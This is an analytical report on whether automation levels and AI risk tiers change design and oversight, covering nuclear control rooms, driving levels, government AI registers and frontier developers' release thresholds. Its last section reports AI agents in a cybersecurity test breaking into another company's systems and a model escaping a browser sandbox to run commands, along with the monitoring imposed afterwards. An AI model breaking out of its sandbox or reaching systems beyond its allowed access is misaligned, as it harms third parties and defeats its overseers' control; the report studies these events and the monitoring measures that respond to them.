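Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation in nuclear plants, doubt that these results apply to complex work. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

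The four experiments show no clear pattern. Performance in routine work improved with more automation in one experiment, worsened in another and did not differ in the other two. Only one measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so a rule that holds for students after a few hours' training may not hold for a control room crew.

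Jamieson and Skraaning also collected their own data, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant followed operating procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. Automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

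Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. The failure was a plant valve that did not close. The computer support kept working, and it might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. In the retailer example, the equivalent would be testing whether clerks can manage without the refund agent by having the courier lose a parcel.

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment could not show a trade-off because it did not measure routine performance. In the awareness test, operators rated how important various readings were, but nobody checked whether they knew the current values. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings of how far automation had put them out of the loop fit the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question is open for complex work, which seems right, since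 neither side has many experiments that test how professionals perform when their automation fails.

A more basic problem is that it can be hard to say what level of automation real work has. In a 1998 simulator experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe how they later tried to reproduce the ratings from the number of automatic devices active in each scenario, how long they ran and how often operators replaced them. They tried many formulas, but none matched the experts' ratings, and almost any classification was possible depending on the formula. Without a way to determine a task's level, nobody can use that level to predict how well people will do the task.

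The same slides describe an experiment at a French simulator in which more automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or the handling of failures. This supports the lumberjack model's prediction that automation improves routine performance, but not its prediction that people handle failures worse. Most participants were engineers working alone rather than operators in a crew, so the experiment has some of the weaknesses that Jamieson and Skraaning see in the laboratory studies.

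### Kaber's defence of levels

Jamieson and Skraaning wrote their 2018 critique in reply to the engineer David Kaber, who had defended levels in the same journal issue. By their account, Kaber admits that experiments on levels have given conflicting results. He still finds levels "handy", and argues that researchers should keep them until they have something better to offer designers.

Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, calls for more detailed descriptions of how people respond at each level, including their performance, workload and awareness in normal and abnormal conditions. He used the driving levels as an example. According to the trade site EE World, his version of level 3 gives the driver more to do than SAE's, particularly in navigating and in monitoring the road and the system.

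Jamieson and Skraaning answer that finer categories will not help if the concept itself is faulty. They add that researchers have had 65 years to make the concept work, and that having no replacement for a theory is no reason to believe it.

The two sides partly have different uses in mind. In his slides, Kaber gives the original levels a small role at the start of a project, when designers would use them to list possible ways of dividing the work and estimate the consequences. Designers would then use other methods, such as studying how people and machines depend on each other in a prototype. A list of options can help the retailer see that its agent could suggest a refund, wait for approval or pay at once, even if the list doesn't predict how many mistakes clerks will catch under each arrangement. But the objections from the control room apply if designers rely on the list for that prediction.

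Thomas Sheridan, who introduced the ten-level scale with Verplank, agreed with neither. In the same journal issue, he expected the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error", as quoted by EE World.

### Whether designers use levels

Reviewers at ExxonMobil used levels when they limited two systems to less than they were technically capable of, but other industries have found levels less helpful. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies for pilots. Several airlines dropped the levels after some experience with them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and the combinations do not fall into a single order from less to more automated. The revised policies let pilots choose the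 combination that suited the situation.

In *Enough Fluff*, Kaliardos (2022), a specialist at the Federal Aviation Administration, explains that the regulator also approves aircraft designs without using automation levels, because a category would hide the details its technical staff need. An approval can involve hundreds of functions, and staff examine what each one does, how the manufacturer has automated it and what assumptions about the pilot it relies on.

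Engineers who automate oil drilling had a similar experience. A technical group had considered two well-known scales over five or six meetings. At a 2014 workshop, the group's speaker, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes. He called the concept of levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. This is weak evidence, because the audience was silent and the account comes from Jamieson, who was in the room but is a critic of levels. The airlines are a better case, because they used levels daily before giving them up. But their policies were for pilots using finished aircraft, so we can learn little from them about how engineers design new ones.

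### A test with naval experts

In *Designing by Degree*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) describe a design project that used autonomy levels from the first sketches to an interface. They wanted a common language for designers, engineers, commanders and policymakers working on fleets of uncrewed boats. They started from an eight-level NASA scale that divides a decision into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. They gave each level a name, such as "task delegation", marked whether the person was in, on or out of the loop, and drew pictures showing who does what.

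They then built one interface for level 4 and another for level 6. At level 4, the system proposes tasks and a person selects one. At level 6, the person sets goals, and the system generates tasks, carries out the best one and reports it, so the person can intervene only after the task has begun. Two experts in naval operations tried both interfaces in a scenario that began calmly and ended with an acute threat, and neither level was better throughout.

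The team therefore designed a third interface that mixed the levels. The system collects and interprets sensor data largely by itself, as in level 6, though the operator can see the unfiltered data. For decisions, it works closer to level 4, ranking the possible actions and explaining its reasons, and the operator can add other actions. It carries out routine manoeuvres without asking but needs approval for dangerous ones. Two more experts tried this interface, and they too preferred different levels for different steps.

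The levels clearly influenced this design. They gave the team two versions to compare, and the comparison showed that no single level fitted the whole job. The evidence that the mixed design is better is much weaker. Two naval experts preferred it, but even if only half of all naval experts would, two chosen at random would both prefer it a quarter of the time. The paper reports no measurements of errors or reaction times. The team also didn't compare its project with one that had no levels, or test whether commanders and engineers understood each other better. Van Tuijn and colleagues write that their claims for the mixed design still need a full evaluation.

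The study also shows that a shared label can hide what happens when the operator doesn't respond. The scale marks level 4 as "in the loop", although the system carries out its own proposal if the person doesn't choose in time. The paper describes the mixed design in one place as carrying out dangerous actions "only after human approval", but in another it also lets the system act once a visible countdown has run out. If an operator were busy with a second boat and didn't respond, the system would hold back a dangerous action under the first rule and carry it out under the second. The naval team would have to write down what the system does when nobody answers, whatever name it gave the level.

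### What the driving levels changed

Cars offer a larger test, because SAE's J3016 levels have spread from engineering into regulation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted them as its categories for automated vehicles. Canellas and Haga (2020) wrote in *Unsafe At Any Level* that level 2 was the highest level many American states allowed without formal regulation. A car's level could therefore help decide which requirements its maker faced, even though SAE says that J3016 itself "imposes no requirements".

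The manufacturer also has some choice over the level. Under J3016, a feature's level depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do, not on a measurement. A company whose car can steer and control its speed on a motorway can leave the driver to watch the road (level 2) or design the system to do so (level 3). A manufacturer that stops at level 2 avoids promising that the car will notice every hazard, and after a crash it can point to the driver's duty to pay attention. This gives it a reason to stay at level 2 even when its technology improves, though it doesn't prove that any company has done so for this reason.

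Canellas and Haga make the more serious charge that the levels contributed to unsafe designs. They begin with Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier in California. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if he had not been paying attention. By the time they wrote, automated vehicles had been involved in six fatal crashes, five of them in Teslas at level 2.

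Canellas and Haga argue that the definition of level 2 driving automation leaves the driver to do whatever the machine cannot. The driver has to watch for hazards, judge when the system has reached its limits and take over at once. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine attentively for long. A driver with little to do loses track of the situation, then has to take over without warning when driving is hardest. Canellas and Haga conclude that the resulting crashes were foreseeable and that regulators should not blame the driver alone.

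The argument that level 2 requires too much of drivers is well supported and fits the results of the meta-analysis. The argument that the levels caused the designs is weaker. Carmakers might have combined automatic steering with speed control even without the levels, because customers wanted it. To show that the levels made a difference, Canellas and Haga would need evidence from inside the companies or a comparison with designs made under different rules. Their criticism is more convincing when it concerns the regulator, which adopted categories that describe what the driver and the car each do without stating how the car must help the driver take over.

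Kaber defends levels but worries about partial automation in cars. He describes a paradox in which drivers who let the car handle small hazards lose practice and become worse at handling the larger ones it leaves to them. He also notes that the current SAE levels do not address safety. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the SAE standard, J3016, excludes automatic emergency braking, so a manufacturer could make a car safer by adding it without changing the car's level.

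A six-level scale has to leave out a lot of detail. Kaliardos counts 24 possible states for the basic driving functions. He treats steering, speed control and responding to hazards as separate functions, and for each he distinguishes normal driving from failures, checking the conditions from performing the function, and decisions from actions. A person or a machine could handle each of these, and the arrangement can change during a journey. He accepts that the six levels help engineers from different fields talk about cars, but he objects to using such a simplified description to design or approve them.

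Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the model for Interface's liability proposal, assigns responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle drives instead of relying on autonomy levels. A company that wants approval for such a vehicle cannot avoid that responsibility by claiming a lower level. This should give the company a reason to plan for failures that a surprised driver could not handle, but in 2025 Interface had no record of the Act's effect on designs.

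Drivers buy a product called Autopilot or Super Cruise and may never see its level. Canellas and Haga argue that companies sell them the fantasy of being a passenger while treating them as fully liable. They cite a survey of 1,212 owners of cars with driver assistance. Enough of the owners were willing to look away from the road or do other things while driving for the researchers to suspect a lack of understanding. The survey does not show how much of this came from the product's name, but it does show that an accurate level in an engineering document is not enough to keep a driver's eyes on the road. A carmaker could test the effect of names by describing the same feature to different groups under different names and asking what a driver may safely do while using it.

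### The case for abandoning levels

In 2012, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, told the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, followed a review of many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels. The board's task force found that the military services were spending significant time and money on competing definitions.

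The task force argued that autonomy levels draw attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator. It said the levels also imply that a vehicle stays at one level throughout a mission, although it may navigate by itself while a person controls its camera. The services had turned the levels into development plans, with each higher level as the next goal. According to the task force, this encouraged "brittle" designs, which work well in expected conditions and fail in others, so the military needed extra people to compensate.

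The task force proposed that designers instead consider which decisions the machine supports for the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander, and how the division of work changes from preparation to the mission to the return. Designers would also state what the system gives up for more autonomy. For example, a plan that is ideal for expected conditions may be harder to change after a surprise.

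The three views would prompt the retailer to ask questions about the refund agent that an entry such as "level 4" would not. The first would cover the team leader and finance manager as well as the clerk. The second would separate an ordinary day from one when the courier loses a lorry full of parcels. In the third, the retailer might notice that a rule for paying familiar claims quickly also makes it harder to stop a new kind of fraud.

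The task force relied on reviews, briefings and observations, and did not compare projects that used levels with projects that did not. One of its examples was drones. A single air patrol often needed 170 support staff, so adding autonomy had not removed the need for people. But the military had also raised its demand from 20 patrols to 85, running day and night, so the example does not show how much of the staffing problem came from levels.

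The proposal had some influence on official plans. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a presentation by the head of the Pentagon's autonomy research group, repeated the recommendation to adopt the three-part framework, but this is not evidence that anyone designed a vehicle differently. Nor did the framework end work on levels, which the Dutch defence ministry was still funding at TNO in 2026. TNO's team nevertheless ended up close to the Board's position, moving from two fixed levels to a design in which the division of work depends on the step of the decision and the danger of the action.

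## Do risk tiers change oversight in companies and public bodies?

A risk tier changes oversight only if four steps work. The retailer has to list the refund agent in its register, put it in the right tier and attach the safeguards that tier requires, and then clerks have to use them. If each step worked for 90% of a company's high-risk systems that reached it, only about 66 in 100 would get the intended oversight (0.9 to the power of 4).

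An auditor needs different evidence for each step. She can test the register by searching for systems missing from it, and the tier by asking a second person to classify the same system. A form can confirm that someone chose a safeguard, but to learn whether staff use it, she would need something like a log of the refunds clerks rejected or the number of planted errors they caught. Most of the evidence comes from public bodies, since some of them have to publish their registers. It is much better for the first two steps than for the last.

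### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government attaches fixed duties to each level of impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before it puts an automated decision system into service. The assessment is an online questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, its weighted questions cover the system's design, algorithm, data, type of decision and impact. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system on one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. The main requirements are:

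| Level | Score | Peer review | Staff training | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 25% | None | None | The system may decide alone |
| 2 | 26–50% | One expert | Written guidance on how the system works | The system may decide alone |
| 3 | 51–75% | One expert | Guidance and a course | A person makes the final decision |
| 4 | 76–100% | Two experts | Guidance and repeated courses, with a check that staff completed them | A person makes the final decision |

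Costs rise most between levels 2 and 3. Suppose a benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a year with a system that scores 50% on the questionnaire, the highest score in level 2. If the system scored 51%, a person would have to make every final decision. At six minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours a year, so the office could need about six more employees.

Carrying out the required measures does not lower a system's impact level. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department can change the level only by completing a new assessment with updated information. Otherwise, a team could promise human review, get a lower level because of it, and then no longer have to provide the review.

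Compliance started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. More followed, and nearly half of the published assessments cover systems at the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. That department may automate more decisions than the others, or the others may publish less. Outsiders can't tell which without a full list of automated decision systems. People whom the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted on the directive's third review asked for such a list, stronger oversight and a check on whether the existing requirements worked.

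The assessments may have improved. People quoted by the World Privacy Forum say that IT departments often handled the early ones, and that the immigration department's assessments improved when a broader mix of staff, such as legal and subject experts, took part. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation draft, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) added a requirement that departments approve assessments, as well as complete and publish them.

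The Canadian evidence therefore goes as far as the second step. It confirms that departments classify some systems and publish the levels, but it does not compare how staff supervised a system, or how many errors they caught, before and after the system received a level.

### The US "high-impact" category

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. A use is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm and train the people who work with it. They must also provide a fail-safe, a way to appeal and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. An agency can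 waive a requirement if meeting it would unacceptably impede critical operations.

US federal agencies list their AI uses in public inventories, which leave out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The inventories listed 2,133 uses for 2024 (FedScoop, *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*) and about 3,600 for 2025 (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Part of the rise comes from better reporting, so a longer inventory doesn't always mean that an agency uses more AI. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, which the agency attributed mainly to including research projects that it had previously left out.

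The share of AI uses that agencies call high-impact varies widely. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports 59% for the Department of Veterans Affairs, 36% for Justice and 23% for Homeland Security, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) marked only two of its nearly 450 uses. Some variation is expected because the agencies do different work, and Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, but the HHS figure is odd because OMB's guidance presumes that uses with a significant effect on health and safety are high-impact. HHS also dropped the label from the few uses it had marked a year earlier, including software that analyses data about the parents or guardians of children separated from their families. FedScoop found no proof of misclassification, and the department did not answer its questions.

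Agencies published inventories before and after the April deadline, so their entries can be roughly compared across it. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared the entries. The table adds the Department of Homeland Security, which published its update in July.

| Agency | What changed in its high-impact uses |
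|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It filled in nine compliance fields for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| State | It retired one pilot, and recorded no established appeal process for the other two uses |
| NASA | Its one use still lacked an independent review and finished monitoring plans |
| Energy | It reclassified both deployed uses as not high-impact |
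| Environmental Protection Agency | It reclassified one use, and another did not yet meet every requirement |
| Homeland Security | It downgraded a few uses and upgraded one |

Agencies withdrew some systems around the deadline, which is stronger evidence of an effect than exists for most frameworks. The Department of Labor also said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the federal standards. But agencies retire software for many reasons, and the inventories don't establish that Veterans Affairs withdrew its four systems because of the rule. A completed inventory field also shows only that staff described a safeguard, not whether they use it.

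The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reduced their duties by moving AI uses to a lower risk class. These changes may have been correct. One of Energy's two uses was Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, which few people would put in the same category as software that helps doctors read breast scans. Homeland Security's changes are harder to judge. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department's border agency downgraded a mobile identity check for travellers, gave no reason and erased its earlier risk management entries. The department also downgraded a database used in screening visa applications, explaining that the output was not a principal basis for any decision.

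Waivers have been rare so far. The Department of Energy had one of the few in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It waived the independent review even though it had classified the tool as not high-impact, which meant the rules did not require a review.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management advised that software supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). In October, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). One official's remark doesn't establish that any particular system lost its supervisor, but it suggests that an agency can require human review and have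 too few people to do it.

### Dutch systems without a risk assessment

The best evidence on how many systems never get a proper assessment comes from the Netherlands. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) summarises a survey of 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using, were testing or had stopped using. The public Algorithm Register contained only 5% of them. The organisations didn't have to register every system and many were experiments, so the other 95% can't all be counted as failures.

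For the 287 systems in use or under test, the court asked whether anyone had made a documented risk assessment. The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), gives these answers:

| Risk assessment | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 132 | 46% |
| No | 81 | 28% |
| Organisation did not know | 74 | 26% |

The widely quoted figure of 54% without an assessment thus combines "no" and "don't know" answers. Some organisations said that a pilot was too new to assess, or that a system used only public information. But a third of the high-risk systems also had no assessment.

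The organisations still gave most systems a class when the court asked for one. They classed 155 as minimal risk, 60 as limited risk and 30 as high risk under the EU's AI Act, and could not place the remaining 42. They had assessments for only 132 systems, so at least 113 of the 245 systems with a class had no known assessment. Many of those classes may be right, because about two-thirds of the surveyed systems mainly supported internal work. But one organisation admitted that it had provisionally put its simple and internal systems in the lowest class and expected some classes to change once it classified them properly.

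Even where an assessment existed, it might not have covered the risks that matter for the system's risk class. The most common kind was a privacy assessment, and the government had no single method for all its organisations. Three organisations each put their fingerprint comparison systems in a different class. They may have used the software for different purposes, which would make different classes correct under the Act.

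The organisations reported all these figures themselves, and the court did not check them. The figures cover the first two steps of the chain and part of the third. The court also asked about results, and for 35% of the systems in use the organisations did not know whether the system met expectations. Organisations that had not measured a system's performance would have struggled to find out whether a safeguard helped.

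The follow-up has been about intentions and registration. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government agreed that thorough risk assessments were important and pointed to existing tools and upcoming legal duties. In August 2025 the cabinet conceded that registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico’s Nederland* (2025). Without a second survey using the same questions, nobody can tell whether the 54% has fallen.

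Organisations also skip risk assessments for technology other than AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dark clouds are looming* (2025) found that the government had skipped mandatory risk assessments for two-thirds of its main cloud services. A new set of AI tiers will probably run into the same problem if the cause is a lack of time or expertise.

### New York employers decide whether they are covered

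New York City's Local Law 144 has no tiers, but it in effect has two classes, covered and not covered. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants for jobs in the city has had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a tool meets this test if its output is the only factor in the decision, the most important one, or a reason to override conclusions based on other factors.

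Two employers can therefore buy the same program and have different duties. The law applies to an employer that gives the program's score 60% of the weight and the interview 40%, but not to one that reverses the weights and never lets the score overrule its interviewers. An outsider who knows which program each employer uses still can't tell which of them has to publish an audit. The US high-impact category has the same weakness because it also depends on how much a decision relies on the output.

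In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

According to Wright and colleagues, the 95% of employers for which they found no audit report were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might use no automated hiring tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have hidden its report on an obscure page. They call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the public can count employers that comply but can't identify those that don't. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply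 to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city, which is a change in practice, though only at one company.

A later and larger search had similar results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, including audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two percentages does not measure violations.

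The published results also look unusually good. Audits report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 40% of women and 50% of men advance, the ratio for women is 0.8, and US regulators treat anything lower as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a bad result can invite a lawsuit, so employers with the worst tools have the most reason not to publish.

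The state Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Enforcement depended on complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

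New York City has a similar problem with its own software. The state's 2026 audit of AI in city agencies criticised reliance on agencies' self-reporting, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools.

### What is known about companies' own tiers

The New York studies cover a legal duty. Outsiders know much less about the tiers that companies adopt voluntarily, because companies rarely publish their internal registers. ExxonMobil's account of its two systems leaves out how often engineers rejected the systems' advice or repairs, and Reavis could only guess how many organisations have a formal scheme for autonomy levels.

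The Dutch court asked about every AI system separately, which is better than asking companies whether they have an AI risk policy. A company with ten systems could answer "yes" to that question after assessing only one. A company survey could ask about each firm's ten most recent systems, including which tier each one received, what the firm changed because of the tier, and when someone last used the safeguard. It should also report how many firms declined to answer, since those that follow their own rules are more likely to reply.

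### Why people classify too low or too high

A team has a reason to under-classify a system whenever a higher tier would require more time or money. Approving every refund at the retailer would take 17 clerks, while two could handle the claims that the agent escalates. If a clerk costs €35,000 a year, a "high" tier that required full approval would add €525,000 a year to the refund team's budget. Suppose the fine for a false classification is €1 million and the chance of getting caught is 5% a year. The expected fine is then €50,000 a year, less than a tenth of the saving. The chance of getting caught would have to exceed 52.5% a year for correct classification to be cheaper.

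The retailer also pays for the agent's mistakes, so the company as a whole has a reason to classify the agent correctly. But the refund manager may gain from a low tier that costs the company money if the clerks' wages come out of her budget and the wrong payments come out of the finance department's.

The Dutch court warned that the AI Act creates this incentive, but did not document a case of an organisation acting on it. To prove that an organisation had classified a system too low, an independent reviewer would have to apply the same criteria to the same system and reach a higher class. The US downgrades and the very small HHS share are good reasons to carry out such a review, but they are not proof.

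A risk officer who will take the blame for an accident, but not for a delay, has the opposite incentive, because she can protect herself by rating everything "high". Wright and colleagues give other reasons why firms comply with rules that may not apply to them, including caution, reputation and sales efforts by audit providers. One employer in their study published a bias audit with a long statement that the rules did not cover its tool.

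Putting too many agents in the high-risk tier can also weaken oversight. If the retailer's review board has 400 hours a year and 40 of the company's 200 agents are high-risk, it can spend ten hours on each. If cautious assessors put 160 agents in that tier, each gets two and a half hours, which cuts the review time for the most dangerous agents by three-quarters.

### Second reviews, published classes and audits

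The most direct remedy is to have someone outside the team reclassify a random sample of systems. The sample should come mainly from the lower tiers, because any systems the team has rated too low will be there. If 16 of the retailer's 160 low-tier agents belonged in a higher tier, a random check of 20 would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer also has to know what to look for, because a poorly prepared one might find almost nothing. When two public bodies in New York read the same 32 companies' documents, one found one problem and the other found at least 17.

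Organisations can also make lowering a system's risk tier as demanding as raising it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told FedScoop that every downgrade should come with a written justification. Keeping the old risk assessment on file would let a later reviewer compare it with the reason for the change. The retailer's register could be set to save a lower tier only after someone from another department had read and signed the justification.

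Publishing the classes lets outsiders do some of the checking. Reporters could spot the US downgrades because agencies had posted both versions of their inventories. Publication had a drawback in New York, where a bad audit result could be used against the employer that posted it. A city could reduce that problem by having employers file audits confidentially with the regulator. It could also require employers that claim an exemption to file a short statement saying which tools they use and why the law does not apply. An inspector could then check much of the "null compliance".

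Another approach is to leave less to the organisation's discretion. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, notes that employers fall outside the city's law as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision, and describes state bills that would close this gap. A rule that covered any tool that scores or ranks applicants would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could check the software to see whether it does either. The rule would over-classify some tools that hardly influence decisions, but fewer tools would escape it.

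Reducing the work required for the higher class weakens the incentive to avoid it. Some Dutch organisations told the court that full assessments take a lot of time, so they start with a short scan and do the full assessment only if the scan indicates a higher risk. Similarly, instead of requiring approval for all 2,000 refunds, the retailer could carefully review the large ones and a random sample of the rest. The refund manager would then have less reason to argue for "medium".

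None of the cases above included a controlled test of these remedies. A government with many agencies could run one cheaply by randomly choosing half of them to get second reviews in the first year and giving the rest theirs in the second. After the first year, independent assessors could classify a sample of systems from both groups and count how many had been put in too low a class. They could also plant errors in the systems' output and count how many the staff caught.

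## Do risk thresholds change what AI developers release?

Companies rarely publish their internal risk tiers, but frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models, publish some of theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published dated accounts of what they did when a model reached a tier. Both classify models mainly by dangerous capability, such as how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and much less by autonomy or operating environment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, lists long-range autonomy as a research topic and sets no threshold for it. The accounts are still useful evidence on whether tiers change conduct, because holding back a model is expensive and a company that does so because of a tier is taking it seriously.

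### The thresholds and their safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a goal.

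Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. Anthropic calls the first two CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What the developer plans or promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Make existing routes to severe harm easier | Sufficient safeguards before release |
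| OpenAI: Critical | Open new routes to severe harm | Sufficient safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | At least "ASL-3" protections, including filters on dangerous requests and security against theft of the model |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers |
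| Anthropic: misalignment in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | A published account of capabilities, monitoring and risk |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical AI development, stronger security, and risk reports with outside review |

The misalignment threshold most resembles the scales in earlier sections because it depends on how much people rely on a system, which sensitive assets it can reach and how well it can act on its own. The same model might therefore cross the threshold in an AI company but not in a shop.

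Neither company has published a number for how good its safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, argues that the framework was "not much of a commitment" because it specified no level of assurance. It also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical models.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" models

*OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High as a precaution, without having established that it crossed the threshold. Controlplane Labs, a blog, alleges that OpenAI left out protections against misalignment that its own framework specified, and defended this by calling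 the wording "ambiguous". If the allegation is right, OpenAI accepted the High rating but decided for itself which safeguards the rating required.

The record for GPT-6 Astra is much fuller. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. The next day it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers got access to its advanced cyber capabilities, and wider access for defensive work was to follow.

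Whether the threshold caused any of this depends on what OpenAI would probably have done without it. The company had another strong reason to be careful. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* links that pause to the break-in, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. The pause might well have happened without any threshold.

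The monitoring rules are better evidence. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The break-in can explain the general rule, but not why Astra got a stricter one. The stricter rule also requires more computing power, roughly 20% more for the work it covers by OpenAI's estimate.

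Even this comparison can't separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the test results behind it. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it. Even without a framework, a company that saw this would have reasons to watch the model closely, such as its legal liability and the safety of its own network. The threshold probably made the response faster and more public, because OpenAI had decided years earlier that such a result would matter.

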